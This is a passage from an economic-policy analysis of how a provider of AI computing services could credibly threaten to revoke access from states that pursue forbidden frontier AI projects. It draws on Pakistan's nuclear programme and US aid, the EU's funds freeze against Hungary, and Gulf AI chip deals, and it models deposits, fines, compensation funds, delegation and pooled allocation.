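The United States cut aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1979, offered it again after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and cut it a second time in 1990, the year after Soviet troops left.

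By late 1978 American officials knew that Pakistan was buying parts for a uranium enrichment plant based on designs stolen from the Netherlands. A 1976 law, the Symington Amendment, banned aid to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that started such projects. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) show that senior officials were reluctant to apply it. In January 1979 they decided not to, because they thought Pakistan was too important. They also considered asking Congress to change the law.

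In early March the deputy secretary of state, Warren Christopher, warned Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, that the aid was at risk. Zia refused to stop. Two assistant secretaries then proposed offering Pakistan $290 million in military and economic aid, but a colleague objected that Congress would never pay a country so evidently trying to build a bomb. By 9 March the evidence was strong enough that officials saw no way to avoid applying the law.

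The government announced the suspension on 6 April. It covered all aid except food, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. and Pakistan at the Crossroads*. Officials agreed to do no more than the law required, and they stopped new commitments while still paying out money already committed. European governments showed little interest in taking a similarly tough line, and Pakistan kept building.

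#### After the Soviet invasion

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and Pakistan became the main route for aid to the Afghans fighting them. By 8 January 1980 the White House was finishing a new aid package for Pakistan. The State Department's *Editorial Note* lists a way around the Symington Amendment among the package's aims. President Carter offered $400 million, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". CIA analysts reported that Pakistani officials now believed the United States had accepted their nuclear programme.

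In 1981 Congress waived the amendment for Pakistan, and the Reagan administration agreed to provide $3.2 billion in aid over six years. Congress also required aid to stop if Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon.

The US government kept aid to Pakistan going partly by changing what counted as a violation. Enrichment had triggered the cutoff in 1979. According to the National Security Archive, when Reagan met Zia in December 1982, he instead asked that Pakistan not assemble or test a nuclear device, share the technology, violate international safeguards, or extract plutonium outside those safeguards. Zia later agreed to limit enrichment to 5 per cent, far below what a bomb needs. When an American official told him in August 1987 that Pakistan had exceeded 90 per cent, Zia replied that the United States would have to take his word.

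From 1985 another law, the Pressler Amendment, allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush made that certification until 1989. It covered only a finished device, so a president could sign it while Pakistan made nearly everything it needed to build one.

The hardest test came in July 1987, when American authorities arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy special steel for centrifuges and beryllium for weapons. Another law required the United States to cut off aid to any government that illegally sought such materials there, directly or through agents. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes the dispute that followed. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, wanted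 to cut the aid to restore the president's credibility. The State Department feared that a cutoff would weaken Reagan in talks with the Soviet Union about Afghanistan, and Reagan continued the aid.

The State Department had some reason to worry, because British and Australian diplomats had suggested a year earlier that, without American aid, Pakistan might seek its own settlement over Afghanistan. The United States risked losing Pakistan's cooperation, which corresponds to the air base in the example.

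Once the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, the United States had much less to lose by cutting off aid to Pakistan. In October 1990 President Bush did not certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and aid stopped. The United States also withheld fighter aircraft for which Pakistan had already paid hundreds of millions of dollars. The cutoff came too late to prevent a Pakistani bomb.

#### How a temporary need helps a defector

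A state can gain by defecting even if it knows that the provider will cut it off as soon as the provider no longer needs it. If the state in the running example cannot undo its defection, it gets 15 a year while the provider needs it and 5 a year afterwards, compared with 10 a year for restraint. With a discount factor of 0.9, defection pays if the need lasts at least seven years, which is less than the nine years Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan.

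Pakistan did keep to the condition against testing until 1998. A test would have been impossible to deny, and no US president could have certified afterwards that Pakistan had no device. This suggests that a threat against an ally can stay credible if the forbidden act is too public for the provider to plausibly ignore. But Pakistan may have had little interest in testing until India tested again in 1998, so the threat may not be why it held off. Training a frontier model is more like enriching uranium than testing a bomb, because it can go on for months while an ally chooses not to ask about it.

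### South Korea and Taiwan

In December 1975 American intelligence analysts estimated that Pakistan and Taiwan could have a simple nuclear device as early as 1978, and South Korea as early as 1979. All three were friendly with the United States, and only Pakistan went on to build a bomb.

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, secretly began work on nuclear weapons after the United States withdrew one of its two infantry divisions, about 20,000 soldiers, in 1971. His government arranged to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. In 1975 American officials warned him that the purchase would endanger financing for South Korea's nuclear power stations and the alliance as a whole. South Korea gave up the plant in January 1976.

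Both warnings arrived together, so the outcome cannot show whether Park cared more about losing the reactors or the soldiers. He had reason to take the warning about the soldiers seriously, because the United States had already withdrawn a division and had just watched South Vietnam fall. The same events had given him a motive to build a bomb.

President Carter's 1977 plan to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea could have undone this success. A state that expects to lose its protection anyway has less reason to keep its promise. Carter suspended the plan in 1979.

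The United States had to press Taiwan repeatedly to limit its nuclear work. After American protests in 1976, Taiwan promised to stop extracting plutonium, and in 1977 the United States demanded further limits. The National Security Archive calls Carter's part in this effort "protracted, but generally successful". Taiwan later resumed some of its restricted work in secret. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States, and Washington made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor.

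The United States had less to lose by offending Taiwan than by offending Pakistan. It wanted better relations with Beijing, and in 1979 it ended formal relations with Taipei. Taiwan still depended on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel, and had almost no other suppliers.

### Hungary and the European Union

Hungary's leverage over the European Union (EU) came from its vote. In December 2022 the EU froze about €6.3 billion of development funds because of concerns about corruption and the rule of law in Hungary. It also withheld other money until Hungary made its courts more independent.

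On 13 December 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, released about €10 billion for Hungary. EU leaders were to decide the next day whether to open membership talks with Ukraine, a decision that required the consent of all 27 members. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, opposed the talks but left the room while the other 26 approved them. He then blocked €50 billion of aid to Ukraine until February 2024.

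The timing suggests an exchange but does not prove one. Hungary had passed a court reform that year, and the Commission said the reform met its conditions. The European Parliament disagreed and sued the Commission in March 2024.

If the Commission did pay for Hungary's consent, it got little in return. Pakistan was useful for as long as the Afghan war lasted, whereas the EU needed Hungary only for particular votes, and Orbán could threaten to block each new one. The EU kept about €20 billion frozen, so it still had something to offer next time.

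Most of that money stayed frozen until Péter Magyar replaced Orbán as prime minister in 2026. His government amended more than 100 laws, and on 13 October the EU released another €4.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). Hungary had permanently lost the rest of the €6.3 billion frozen in 2022, about €2 billion, because EU funds lapse if a country does not use them in time. Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) reports that in November the Commission partly approved a further €10 billion payment from its recovery fund.

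The EU therefore kept much of its freeze in place for nearly four years against a member that could veto its foreign policy. Withholding grants cost it no revenue, and Hungary's vetoes usually hurt it less than losing Pakistan's help would have hurt the United States. The EU also released the money after Hungary changed its laws, so other members could see that reform would restore funding. It is harder to say whether the freeze helped defeat Orbán, since Hungarian voters had many other reasons to want a change.

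### Why dependence can strengthen a threat

Pakistan's case supports the view that alliances weaken threats. In its commentary on the documents, the National Security Archive concludes that it is difficult to stop a determined country, especially an ally, because other priorities can outweigh nonproliferation.

Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, examined West Germany's interest in the bomb from 1954 to 1969. He concluded that to keep an ally from building nuclear weapons, a powerful state may have to threaten to abandon it as well as promise to defend it. A common theory holds that the promise alone can be enough. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969.

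The running example suggests why such a threat could work even though the United States would have lost a great deal by leaving West Germany to face the Soviet Union alone. Suppose the provider also protects the recipient, and this protection is worth 40 a year to the recipient. If the provider threatens to withdraw both the protection and the service, the recipient would lose 50 in a cutoff instead of 10. It would then be deterred if it thought the chance of a cutoff was at least 10 per cent, compared with 50 per cent before. A government that relies on foreign soldiers for its survival can therefore be deterred by a threat that its protector would probably not carry out.

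An alliance can therefore make a cutoff less likely and still strengthen deterrence. In this example, deterrence works even if the alliance makes the provider up to five times less likely to cut off benefits.

Protection also makes defection less tempting. South Korea and West Germany could rely on American forces instead of their own nuclear weapons. Pakistan was building a bomb mainly because it feared an attack by India, and it never got the guarantee it wanted against one. The American ambassador in Islamabad, Arthur Hummel, wrote in March 1979 that only a bold offer on security could meet Pakistan's needs. More money would not have replaced the bomb, so Pakistan had more to gain from defecting than an ally under American protection did.

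But a threat of abandonment may encourage an ally to build its own weapon if the ally begins to doubt its protector. If the threat makes an independent weapon look twice as useful, raising the gain from defecting from 5 to 10, the ally is deterred only if it thinks abandonment is at least 20 per cent likely. The provider has to make the ally worried enough to stop the project without convincing it that it will need its own weapon.

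### What separates the cases

The table sets the cases side by side, with Pakistan divided into three periods.

| Case | What else the provider wanted | What the recipient could lose | How long the need lasted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 1979 | A stable, friendly government | Modest aid | No clear end | The US cut aid, but the project continued |
| Pakistan, 1980s | Help in the Afghan war | Billions of dollars in aid | About nine years | Aid and the project both continued |
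| Pakistan, 1990 | Much less | The same aid | Over | The US cut aid too late |
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Stability in Korea and Japan | Military protection and reactor finance | No clear end | It gave up the French plant |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | Little | Weapons and reactor fuel | No urgent need | It stopped, resumed in secret and stopped again |
| Hungary, 2023 | Consent on Ukraine | About €30 billion | One vote at a time | The EU released a third of the money |

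An ally's dependence on the provider seems to matter more than how close the two countries are. South Korea was a closer ally than Pakistan and still gave way, because it could not replace what the United States provided. Pakistan could do without American money, as it had just shown, and CIA analysts thought that Libya and other Islamic countries might help pay for its programme.

The provider's need matters most when it is urgent. The United States also wanted good relations with Pakistan in 1979, but it could tolerate worse relations for a while. When a war or summit means the provider needs the recipient's cooperation by a certain date, the recipient has a better opportunity to defect or ask for its money back.

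There are too few cases to separate these causes. South Korea and Pakistan differed at once in how much they depended on the United States, how much it protected them and how urgently it needed their help. The best-known cases may also make threats look weaker than they are, because a government that believes a threat may never start a project for historians to study.

### American AI partnerships in the Gulf

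The agreements between the United States and Gulf states supply computing power to friendly governments that the United States needs for other purposes. The agreements do not require those governments to give up frontier AI in return for chips, and the conditions of the agreements have changed quickly.

The United States agreed on a framework for AI cooperation with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in May 2025. Days later, *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) set out ways to judge whether President Trump had used America's considerable leverage to reduce the risks. In November, the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each (Soliman, 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*).

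On 10 July 2026 the department went much further. A rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) removed the licence requirement on advanced AI chips for Emirati government agencies, G42, its company Core42, and eight American firms, including Microsoft and OpenAI, along with those firms' subsidiaries. Neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

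The department's reasons seem to describe what the United States could lose by falling out with the UAE. They include Emirati help during the American campaign against Iran (Operation Epic Fury), more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States, and the UAE's position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East.

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that the United States received little in return. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and offered no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia. The licences for earlier shipments had set security conditions and limited Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres. The new rule dropped the security conditions for these buyers. An American rule on remote access that followed in November may have restored part of the limit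 on remote use.

The one remaining deadline is 6 April 2027, when the approvals for G42 and Core42 expire. If the two have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep their status. This condition depends on who owns the companies rather than on what they build. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which would make the company easier for the US government to supervise. But those investors and the eight American firms on the list would also lose money in a cutoff, so the government could face pressure at home as well as from Abu Dhabi.

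#### How much leverage chips give

The UAE depends on the United States for its AI plans, much as South Korea depended on it for defence. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that the United States can set conditions because only it can currently supply high-end chips at scale.

Unlike an aid cutoff to Pakistan, a chip cutoff could also slow the forbidden project itself. If a cutoff reduced the gain from defecting in the running example from 5 to 2, the chance of revocation needed to deter the recipient would fall from 50 per cent to about 38 per cent.

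This advantage shrinks with every delivery. If G42 ran 35,000 Blackwell chips together, it could exceed the training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty in less than a day, and refusing to send more chips would not prevent that.

The UAE's current value to the United States is closer to Pakistan's in the 1980s. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, links the July decision to the Emirates' growing role in American strategy towards Iran. While that conflict lasts, an administration that discovered a forbidden training run in Abu Dhabi would have the same reason to overlook it that Reagan had to overlook Pakistan's nuclear programme. It might act once the conflict was over, but the run could be finished by then, since training takes months rather than the years Pakistan needed to build a bomb.

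The UAE cannot be sure of keeping its access either. Leber and colleagues think the July decision could be vulnerable if relationships in the region shift or a new administration takes office. They read the Emirati investor MGX's further investment in a data centre near Paris, built around the French AI company Mistral, as a sign of interest in alternatives to American and Chinese technology. If such alternatives become good enough, the UAE will have less to lose from an American cutoff.

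Agreement among suppliers could limit this. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including the UAE, Qatar and Israel, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. It sets out a common understanding of which technologies are sensitive, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). That would make it easier for suppliers to act together against an outsider. If the defector were a signatory, the others would first have to agree to punish a partner.

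## Making revocation pay: partial cuts, bonds, compensation and delegation

An agreement can change in advance what the decision-maker gains or loses from a cutoff. It can make the cutoff smaller, pay the provider for carrying it out, fine the provider for serving a defector, or give the decision to someone with less to lose.

Many such devices can also encourage the provider to revoke benefits from states that have kept their promise. In the running example, revoking costs the provider 4 in fees whether or not the state has defected. A reward of 5 for any revocation would make the threat believable, but the provider would also gain by cutting off compliant states. To work, a reward has to depend on what the state did.

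### Withdrawing part of the service

A defector that loses half the service gets 5 from the other half and 5 from defecting, which equals the 10 it would have got from restraint, so cutting half is just enough to remove the gain from defecting. The provider loses 2 instead of 4. It would still rather do nothing if it considered only that year, but a provider that wants to deter later states needs a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.4.

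But a half cut deters only if the state is sure it will happen. For any cut to deter, the share withdrawn multiplied by the chance of withdrawal has to be at least one half. Suppose a provider is 30 per cent likely to cut off everything, 70 per cent likely to cut off three quarters, and 90 per cent likely to cut off half. The products are 0.3, 0.525 and 0.45, so only the threat to withdraw three quarters deters.

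Smaller cuts also leave less room for mistakes. If the provider wrongly punishes some complying states, deterrence depends on the share withdrawn multiplied by the difference between the chance of punishment after defection and the chance after restraint. With a half cut, even one wrongful punishment per hundred complying states is too many to deter defection, although each one does the innocent state less harm.

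#### Which part to withdraw

The calculation assumes that half the service is worth half as much. But if the provider halves the state's quota and lets the state choose what to give up, it will give up what it needs least. If the value of the service rises with the square root of its volume, the state loses only about 2.9 of its 10 when the volume is halved. To take away 5, the provider has to withdraw three quarters of the volume, which costs it 3 in fees.

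The provider does better to choose particular benefits. It has to remove at least 5 in value at the lowest cost to itself, so it should start with whatever is worth most to the recipient per unit of provider loss. Suppose the service has three parts:

- Early access to the newest models is worth 4 to the state. The provider would lose only 0.5 by withdrawing it, because other customers are waiting for the capacity.
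- Technical support is worth 2 and would cost the provider 1.
- Ordinary model access is worth 4 and would cost the provider 2.5.

| What the provider withdraws | State's loss | Provider's loss | Chance of withdrawal needed | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 4 | 50% | 0.40 |
| Half of each part | 5 | 2 | 100% | 0.25 |
| Newest models and support | 6 | 1.5 | 83% | 0.20 |
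| Ordinary access only | 4 | 2.5 | Cannot deter | – |

Withdrawing the newest models and support hurts the state more than halving the whole service evenly, and it costs the provider less. Because of renegotiation, a provider that could punish only by withholding the whole service had to tolerate defection a quarter of the time. With this narrower punishment, the figure falls to about 17 per cent.

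The same rule can guide what goes into an agreement. Early access, engineering help and security advice suit it better than large volumes of ordinary computing time sold at a high margin. But the provider's loss from revocation should not fall below zero. If the benefit is a discount, a provider that withdraws it earns more as long as the state keeps buying, so it has an incentive to withdraw the discount from states that comply as well as from those that defect.

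### A deposit from the recipient

A recipient could pay a deposit before the agreement begins and lose it to the provider in a cutoff. If the provider keeps the deposit whenever it revokes, no amount will make it revoke only after a defection. Revoking after a defection loses the provider 4 in fees, so the deposit must be more than 4 to make revocation worthwhile. After restraint, the provider gets 10 if it continues the benefit and 6 plus the deposit if it revokes, so any deposit above 4 also tempts it to cut off a state that has done nothing wrong.

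The provider must therefore be able to collect the deposit only if someone else finds that the state defected. These findings do not always have to be correct. Suppose the provider must revoke first and then ask an independent panel for the deposit, and the panel agrees in 80 per cent of genuine cases and 10 per cent of false ones. With a deposit of *B*, the provider expects 0.8*B* from cutting off a defector, which exceeds the 4 it loses in fees if *B* is more than 5. It expects 0.1*B* from cutting off a complying state, which exceeds the lost fees only if *B* is more than 40. Any deposit between 5 and 40 therefore gives the provider a reason to cut off a defector but not a complying state. If the panel agreed with whatever the provider said, both limits would be 4 and no deposit would lie between them.

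The deposit also has to cover the provider's losses for as long as the cutoff lasts. A provider that collects 5 once but loses 4 every year will soon want its customer back. The panel could hold a larger sum and pay the provider a little over 4 for each year the service stays off.

#### Buying the provider's silence

A state that has defected can still offer the provider money to keep serving it. With a deposit of 5, the provider gets 5 by revoking and 4 by continuing, so a payment of just over 1 would persuade it to continue. If the state then got its deposit back, it would end up with nearly 14, more than the 10 it would get from restraint.

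A larger deposit can prevent this. The state has to pay the provider a bribe of at least *B* − 4, which leaves the state with at most 19 − *B*, so a deposit of 9 removes the gain. Another option is a rule that the state loses the deposit as soon as the panel rules against it. The deposit goes to the provider if it revokes and to a neutral fund if it doesn't. A state that bribes the provider then loses *B* as well as the bribe and keeps at most 19 − 2*B*, so a deposit of 4.5 is enough.

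A deposit of more than 5 would deter defection under this rule even if the provider never revoked anything, because the state would lose more money than it gained. A provider's willingness to revoke matters most when the state cannot afford that deposit or when the gain from defecting is larger than expected.

#### Hostages

A deposit is a modern form of what the economist Oliver Williamson called a hostage, something a trading partner puts at risk so that others can rely on it. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) distinguishes commitments, which are reciprocal and support exchange, from threats, which are one side's attempt to gain an advantage. Williamson observed that both appear mainly where someone has made a specialised, irreversible investment.

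AI agreements would create such investments without anyone planning them. A ministry that builds its software around one provider's models loses much of that work if the provider cuts it off. A provider that builds a data centre in the state's territory may also lose the use of it after a cutoff. The state therefore has more to lose by defecting, and the provider has more to lose by walking away from a state that complies. But the risk of losing the data centre also makes the provider slower to punish a state that defects.

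The two kinds of hostage differ in what the provider gains by revoking. It collects a cash deposit, which gives it an incentive to revoke but also tempts it to make false accusations, so the deposit needs an independent finding. The provider collects nothing when the ministry's software becomes useless, so the software has neither effect and needs no such finding.

### Fining the provider for serving a defector

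An agreement could penalise the provider for failing to revoke instead of rewarding it for revoking. In the running example, a fine of 5 for serving a defector would reduce the provider's payoff from 4 to −1, so it would revoke. The fine applies only after a defection, so with a complying state the provider would still get 10 by serving and 6 by revoking. If the recipient believes the threat, the provider never has to pay the fine.

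Candel-Sánchez (2014), in *Incentives for Conditional Aid Effectiveness*, worked out such a scheme for foreign aid. In his model, a government decides how far to reform, and a donor that cares about the country's poverty then decides how much to give. Reform makes aid more effective but hurts the government politically. In his numerical example, each unit of aid does twice as much good after full reform. The best outcome for the donor is full reform and 4.875 units of aid. But since the donor gives more when people are poorer, the government carries out only about 15 per cent of the reform and receives 8.285 units.

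His fine is larger the further the recipient falls short of full reform. A donor pays 2.5 for every unit of aid it gives to a government that has done nothing, and pays no fine once reform is complete. His formulas imply that the fine reduces aid to a government that does nothing from 9.5 to 8.25. This small reduction is enough to make full reform the better choice for the government, because reform is worth 9.375 after its political cost, which is less than the government would get for doing nothing without the fine but more than it gets with the fine.

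The right fine in this model depends on the cost of reform, which only the government knows. Candel-Sánchez therefore has the government report that cost at the same time as the donor chooses how severe its own fine will be. He proves that this leads to an honest report and full reform. An AI agreement might work with a simpler mechanism, because the fine in the running example only has to exceed the provider's fees, which auditors can check.

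#### Who would collect the fine

Candel-Sánchez suggests either a treaty among donors or an international agency. He expects most donors to respect such a treaty because they are governed by law and breaking it would damage their reputation. But he accepts that each donor would be tempted to go back on it, and that the World Bank and the IMF have lost credibility as enforcers. An AI treaty would be harder to enforce, because the leading providers would probably include the United States and China, and it is hard to imagine an agency that could make either pay.

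If the provider paid a deposit in advance, nobody would need to collect money from it later. Candel-Sánchez proposes that donors put up a bond with each package of aid and get all of it back only if the recipient meets the conditions. For an AI agreement, the refund should instead depend on how the provider responds to a defection. Otherwise a provider that promptly cut off a defector would still lose money, and would have no reason to admit that a defection had happened.

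Public scrutiny at home can have a similar effect to a fine, because officials who expect to be investigated have something to lose by continuing to pay. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006) describes a school programme in Tanzania in which only about 20 per cent of the money for textbooks reached schools. After Norwegian media discussed the findings, Norway's Auditor General investigated whether the embassy had been wrong to keep releasing money.

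A provider facing a fine will also want as few findings of defection as possible. Candel-Sánchez warns that an agency penalised for improper payments may respond by setting easier conditions. The United States did something similar in the 1980s, when it kept narrowing what it counted as a violation by Pakistan. The people who define and investigate defection should therefore not be the ones who would pay the fine.

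### Compensating the firm

When a government decides whether to revoke a benefit but a firm would lose sales, the government could promise to cover the firm's losses. Villanger proposes this for his model of a donor, a recipient and a road-building company. The recipient wins the company's help by paying more than the ordinary price, so the donor would guarantee the company the difference if it lost the higher-priced contract. Norway already had an institute that guaranteed its companies' business in poor countries.

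The donor will keep this promise voluntarily if the guarantee costs it less than giving in would. In the earlier example with an AI firm and its government, the defecting state offered the firm an extra 1 a year. The government gets 7 when the state shows restraint and −2 when the firm keeps serving a state that defects. A guarantee of 1 is therefore believable, because the government would much rather pay the firm that amount than lose 9.

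But in a cutoff, an AI firm also loses its ordinary fees of 4 a year. If the state soon returns to restraint, the government can afford to cover those fees for a year or two. If the defection is permanent, the government would rather let the service continue, which gives it −2 a year, than revoke it and compensate the firm, which gives it −4. Even the smallest payment that would stop the firm from moving business abroad in protest, about 3.1 a year, is too much.

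Villanger notes that a donor and a company in the same country can sign an enforceable contract, so the company doesn't have to rely on the donor's goodwill. In this case, such a contract would reassure the company but weaken the threat, because a government that must pay 4 whenever it revokes has a new reason not to.

#### A fund paid for in advance

The promise of compensation works better if the money is set aside in advance, so that neither the firm nor the government has to find it when a cutoff comes. Suppose providers serve fifty states, earn 4 from each, and expect to have to cut off one in a typical year. A levy of 2 per cent on those fees would raise 4 a year, enough to replace the lost income from one state. The government must not be able to take back unused money, or it would again save 4 by doing nothing.

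Governments that benefit from restraint could also contribute. This would be fairer than charging only the firms, since each firm gets a small part of the benefit, but every contributor would prefer the others to pay. Collecting the levy as a condition of selling under the agreement would make it harder to avoid paying.

A firm that is fully compensated for a cutoff has no reason to avoid states that are likely to defect, or to limit how much it sells them. It may also claim for fees it has already replaced by selling the same capacity to somebody else. The fund should therefore cover perhaps four fifths of the losses that remain after resale. If it paid more than the firm had lost, the firm would profit from accusations against its customers.

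### Giving the decision to somebody else

A provider that cannot trust itself to revoke a benefit can delegate the decision to someone who will. Svensson proposed this as a remedy for the Samaritan's dilemma. A donor would give part of its aid budget to an international agency that cares less about poverty than the donor does. The agency would send less extra aid to countries that stayed poor, so their governments would gain less from neglecting reform.

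The idea works badly when the only choice is between serving and revoking. In the grant version of the running example, the provider pays 4 to supply the service. Suppose the decision-maker counts the harm to the recipient's people as a loss of *h*. After a defection, it gets −4 by continuing and −*h* by revoking. After restraint, it gets 2 by continuing and 6 − *h* by revoking. It revokes in both cases if *h* is below 4, so making the agency softer or tougher only changes whether it serves everybody or cuts everybody off. Svensson's model avoids this because the agency varies the amount of aid instead of choosing between all and nothing.

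#### When a softer agent is better

Even for aid, the tougher agency is not always the right choice. In *Samaritan Agents*, Hagen (2003) studied a donor that divides a fixed budget between two countries. The countries first decide how much to invest in their own economies. The donor then sends its money, which does more good per dollar in one country than in the other. Because a country that earns more receives less aid, each keeps only part of what it gains by investing.

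How large a part depends on the donor's dislike of inequality. Suppose a dollar of aid does twice as much good in the efficient country. With one moderate level of concern about inequality, a donor sends both countries money in a way that lets each keep half of any extra income. A donor half as concerned lets the efficient country keep two thirds and the inefficient one only a third. (In Hagen's notation, these donors have an inequality aversion of 1 and 0.5.)

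The donor would then gain by encouraging the inefficient country to invest, since replacing a dollar of income there takes twice as much aid. It can do this by handing the budget to an agency that cares more about equality than the donor does. A donor that already cares a great deal about equality should instead choose an agency that cares less about it, as Svensson recommended.

Hagen points out that this fits some of what donors do. In 2001 the United States gave more than a quarter of its aid through multilateral agencies and France gave almost 40 per cent, although those agencies pay more attention to need than either government does. But governments use international agencies for many reasons, such as sharing costs, so the figures do not show that either government was trying to improve recipients' incentives.

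#### An agency that ignores sales

For an AI agreement, the natural choice is an agency that ignores sales revenue. In the running example, it would get 0 after a defection and 6 after restraint, whether it served or revoked. Even a slight preference for following the published rules would therefore make it revoke after a defection and continue after restraint. Villanger similarly concludes that an aid agency can have ordinary views about poverty as long as it has no interest in the company's decisions.

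An agency that also counted the danger of helping a forbidden project would be more dependable. In the three-party example, the government loses 2 by serving a defector and gains 1 by serving a state that complies, so it wants to follow the rule in both cases. This suggests giving the decision to security officials who have some duty to consider loyal customers, rather than to a trade ministry.

But the agency will acquire interests of its own. Aid agencies are under pressure to spend their budgets, which Monkam (2012) calls the "Money-Moving Syndrome" in *International donor agencies' incentive structures and foreign aid effectiveness*. Svensson cites research on Sida, the Swedish aid agency, in which only 2 per cent of those interviewed said promotions depended on how well a person's past projects had done. Many of Sida's country departments paid out as much as 40 per cent of the year's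 money in the last two months, and some division chiefs invented projects to use up what remained.

An AI agency would also become reluctant to revoke benefits if its budget or prestige depended on how many states it served. If it were praised for the number of violations it caught, it might revoke too readily. Candel-Sánchez recommends that withdrawing promised money should not hurt the donor department's budget or the responsible official's position. The same protection should cover an official who decides that an accusation is unfounded.

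Delegation also lasts only as long as the government leaves the agency alone. A government that would lose 4 from a cutoff will overrule the agency if the political damage from doing so is less than 4. If the defector hosts the air base from the earlier example, the loss from a cutoff is 12, so the government would accept up to three times as much political damage to prevent it. A government could make overruling the agency harder by requiring a public vote or the consent of other members.

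### Competition for a fixed pool

A provider can also arrange for other states to receive whatever a defector loses. Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, proposed this after finding that lenders released promised money whether or not borrowers carried out reforms. He blamed the usual practice of having one party commit a sum to each country and another decide later whether to pay it. By then the money has no other use, so withholding it seems to achieve nothing.

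Under his proposal, the donor commits one sum to a group of countries and later divides it according to their relative performance. Paying a country that has not reformed then leaves less money for one that has. Comparing countries also helps the donor judge them, because if all of them miss a target in the same year, a shared cause such as a fall in export prices is more likely than neglect by every country at once.

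Suppose an AI provider promises a fixed amount of computing capacity to four states, each of which normally gets a service worth 10 and pays 4. If one defects, the provider divides the defector's share among the other three. If they want the extra capacity and pay the usual price, the provider loses nothing. If they will pay only half price, revocation costs the provider 2. This resembles reselling freed capacity, except that the provider has found the buyers in advance.

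With grants, the pool mainly protects states that comply. A provider that pays 4 to serve each state is normally tempted to stop and save the money, but if it has to spend the whole pool anyway, it saves nothing by dropping a state. Like the agency that ignores revenue, it can follow the rules at no cost to itself.

The other recipients also come to want enforcement, because each gains when a defector loses its share. They may report suspicious projects that the provider would have missed. They may also accuse a rival falsely, so the pool, like a deposit, needs an independent finding that a recipient defected.

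#### Ranking and uncertainty

An AI agreement should not copy the ranking too closely. A donor can sensibly give more to the country that did best, because reform is a matter of degree, but a state either keeps its promise not to build frontier AI or breaks it. If all four states comply, the provider should therefore divide the pool equally. Under a ranking, the state that came last would lose part of its service without having defected, and would have less reason to comply next year.

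Competition can also make supplies uncertain. Svensson replies that it should reduce uncertainty if the same shocks tend to hit all the recipients. He also addresses the separate objection that competition could be very costly, answering that a donor can put only part of its aid into the pool. An AI provider could do the same. In the running example, the pooled part has to be worth at least 5 to each state, so that a state that defects and keeps the rest still loses at least as much as it gained. The provider could therefore guarantee up to half the value of the service outside the pool, which would let hospitals plan ahead.

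He also expects managers in aid agencies to resist, because a central decision reduces their discretion and forces harder choices on them. In an AI company, the sales team responsible for a defecting state would have the same complaint if that state's capacity went to a colleague's customer.

#### Collusion and small groups

The proposal assumes that recipients do not cooperate with one another. Suppose two states share a pool and the provider divides all of it between them according to their relative conduct. If both defect, neither has behaved better, so each keeps its service and gets 15. If one returns to restraint, it takes the whole pool and gets 20, assuming twice the service is worth twice as much to it, while the defector gets 5.

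Each state is therefore tempted to leave the arrangement. But if they expect restraint and 10 each from then on once either does so, a patient state will stay. It compares 15 every year with 20 once and 10 afterwards, and continues to defect if its discount factor is at least 0.5. With more states, the first to leave wins a larger prize, so collusion requires more patience:

| States sharing the pool | Discount factor at which they can all keep defecting |
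|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.94 |

These figures overstate the pool's value, because a state can rarely use ten times its normal service. If a second share is worth only half as much as the first, a state in a group of two gets 15 whether it leaves the arrangement or stays, so it has no reason to leave.

If every state defected, the provider could refuse to supply any of them, but it would then lose all its fees, and the original credibility problem would return on a larger scale. An AI agreement might have only a handful of recipients able to attempt a frontier project, and they would meet regularly. The pool of recipients would be safer if it also included many states that had no such ambitions and would gladly take a defector's share.

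#### What happens in practice

The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, the International Development Association, has for decades divided much of its money by a formula that favours governments it rates highly. Donors can therefore run a shared pool for many years. But the ratings cover a government's policies in general, so the fund is weaker evidence on whether a pool would make anyone punish a particular broken promise.

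A recipient may also be able to get similar benefits elsewhere. A review by the Expert Group for Aid Studies (2023) concludes that competition from new donors has made policy conditions less effective. An AI pool's conditions would also become less effective if an outside supplier offered a good substitute. A state that could replace 6 of the 10 elsewhere would lose only 4 by leaving the pool, less than the 5 it gained by defecting. It would then defect even if the provider were entirely willing to cut it off.

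## Taking the decision away from the provider: automatic cutoffs and expiring access

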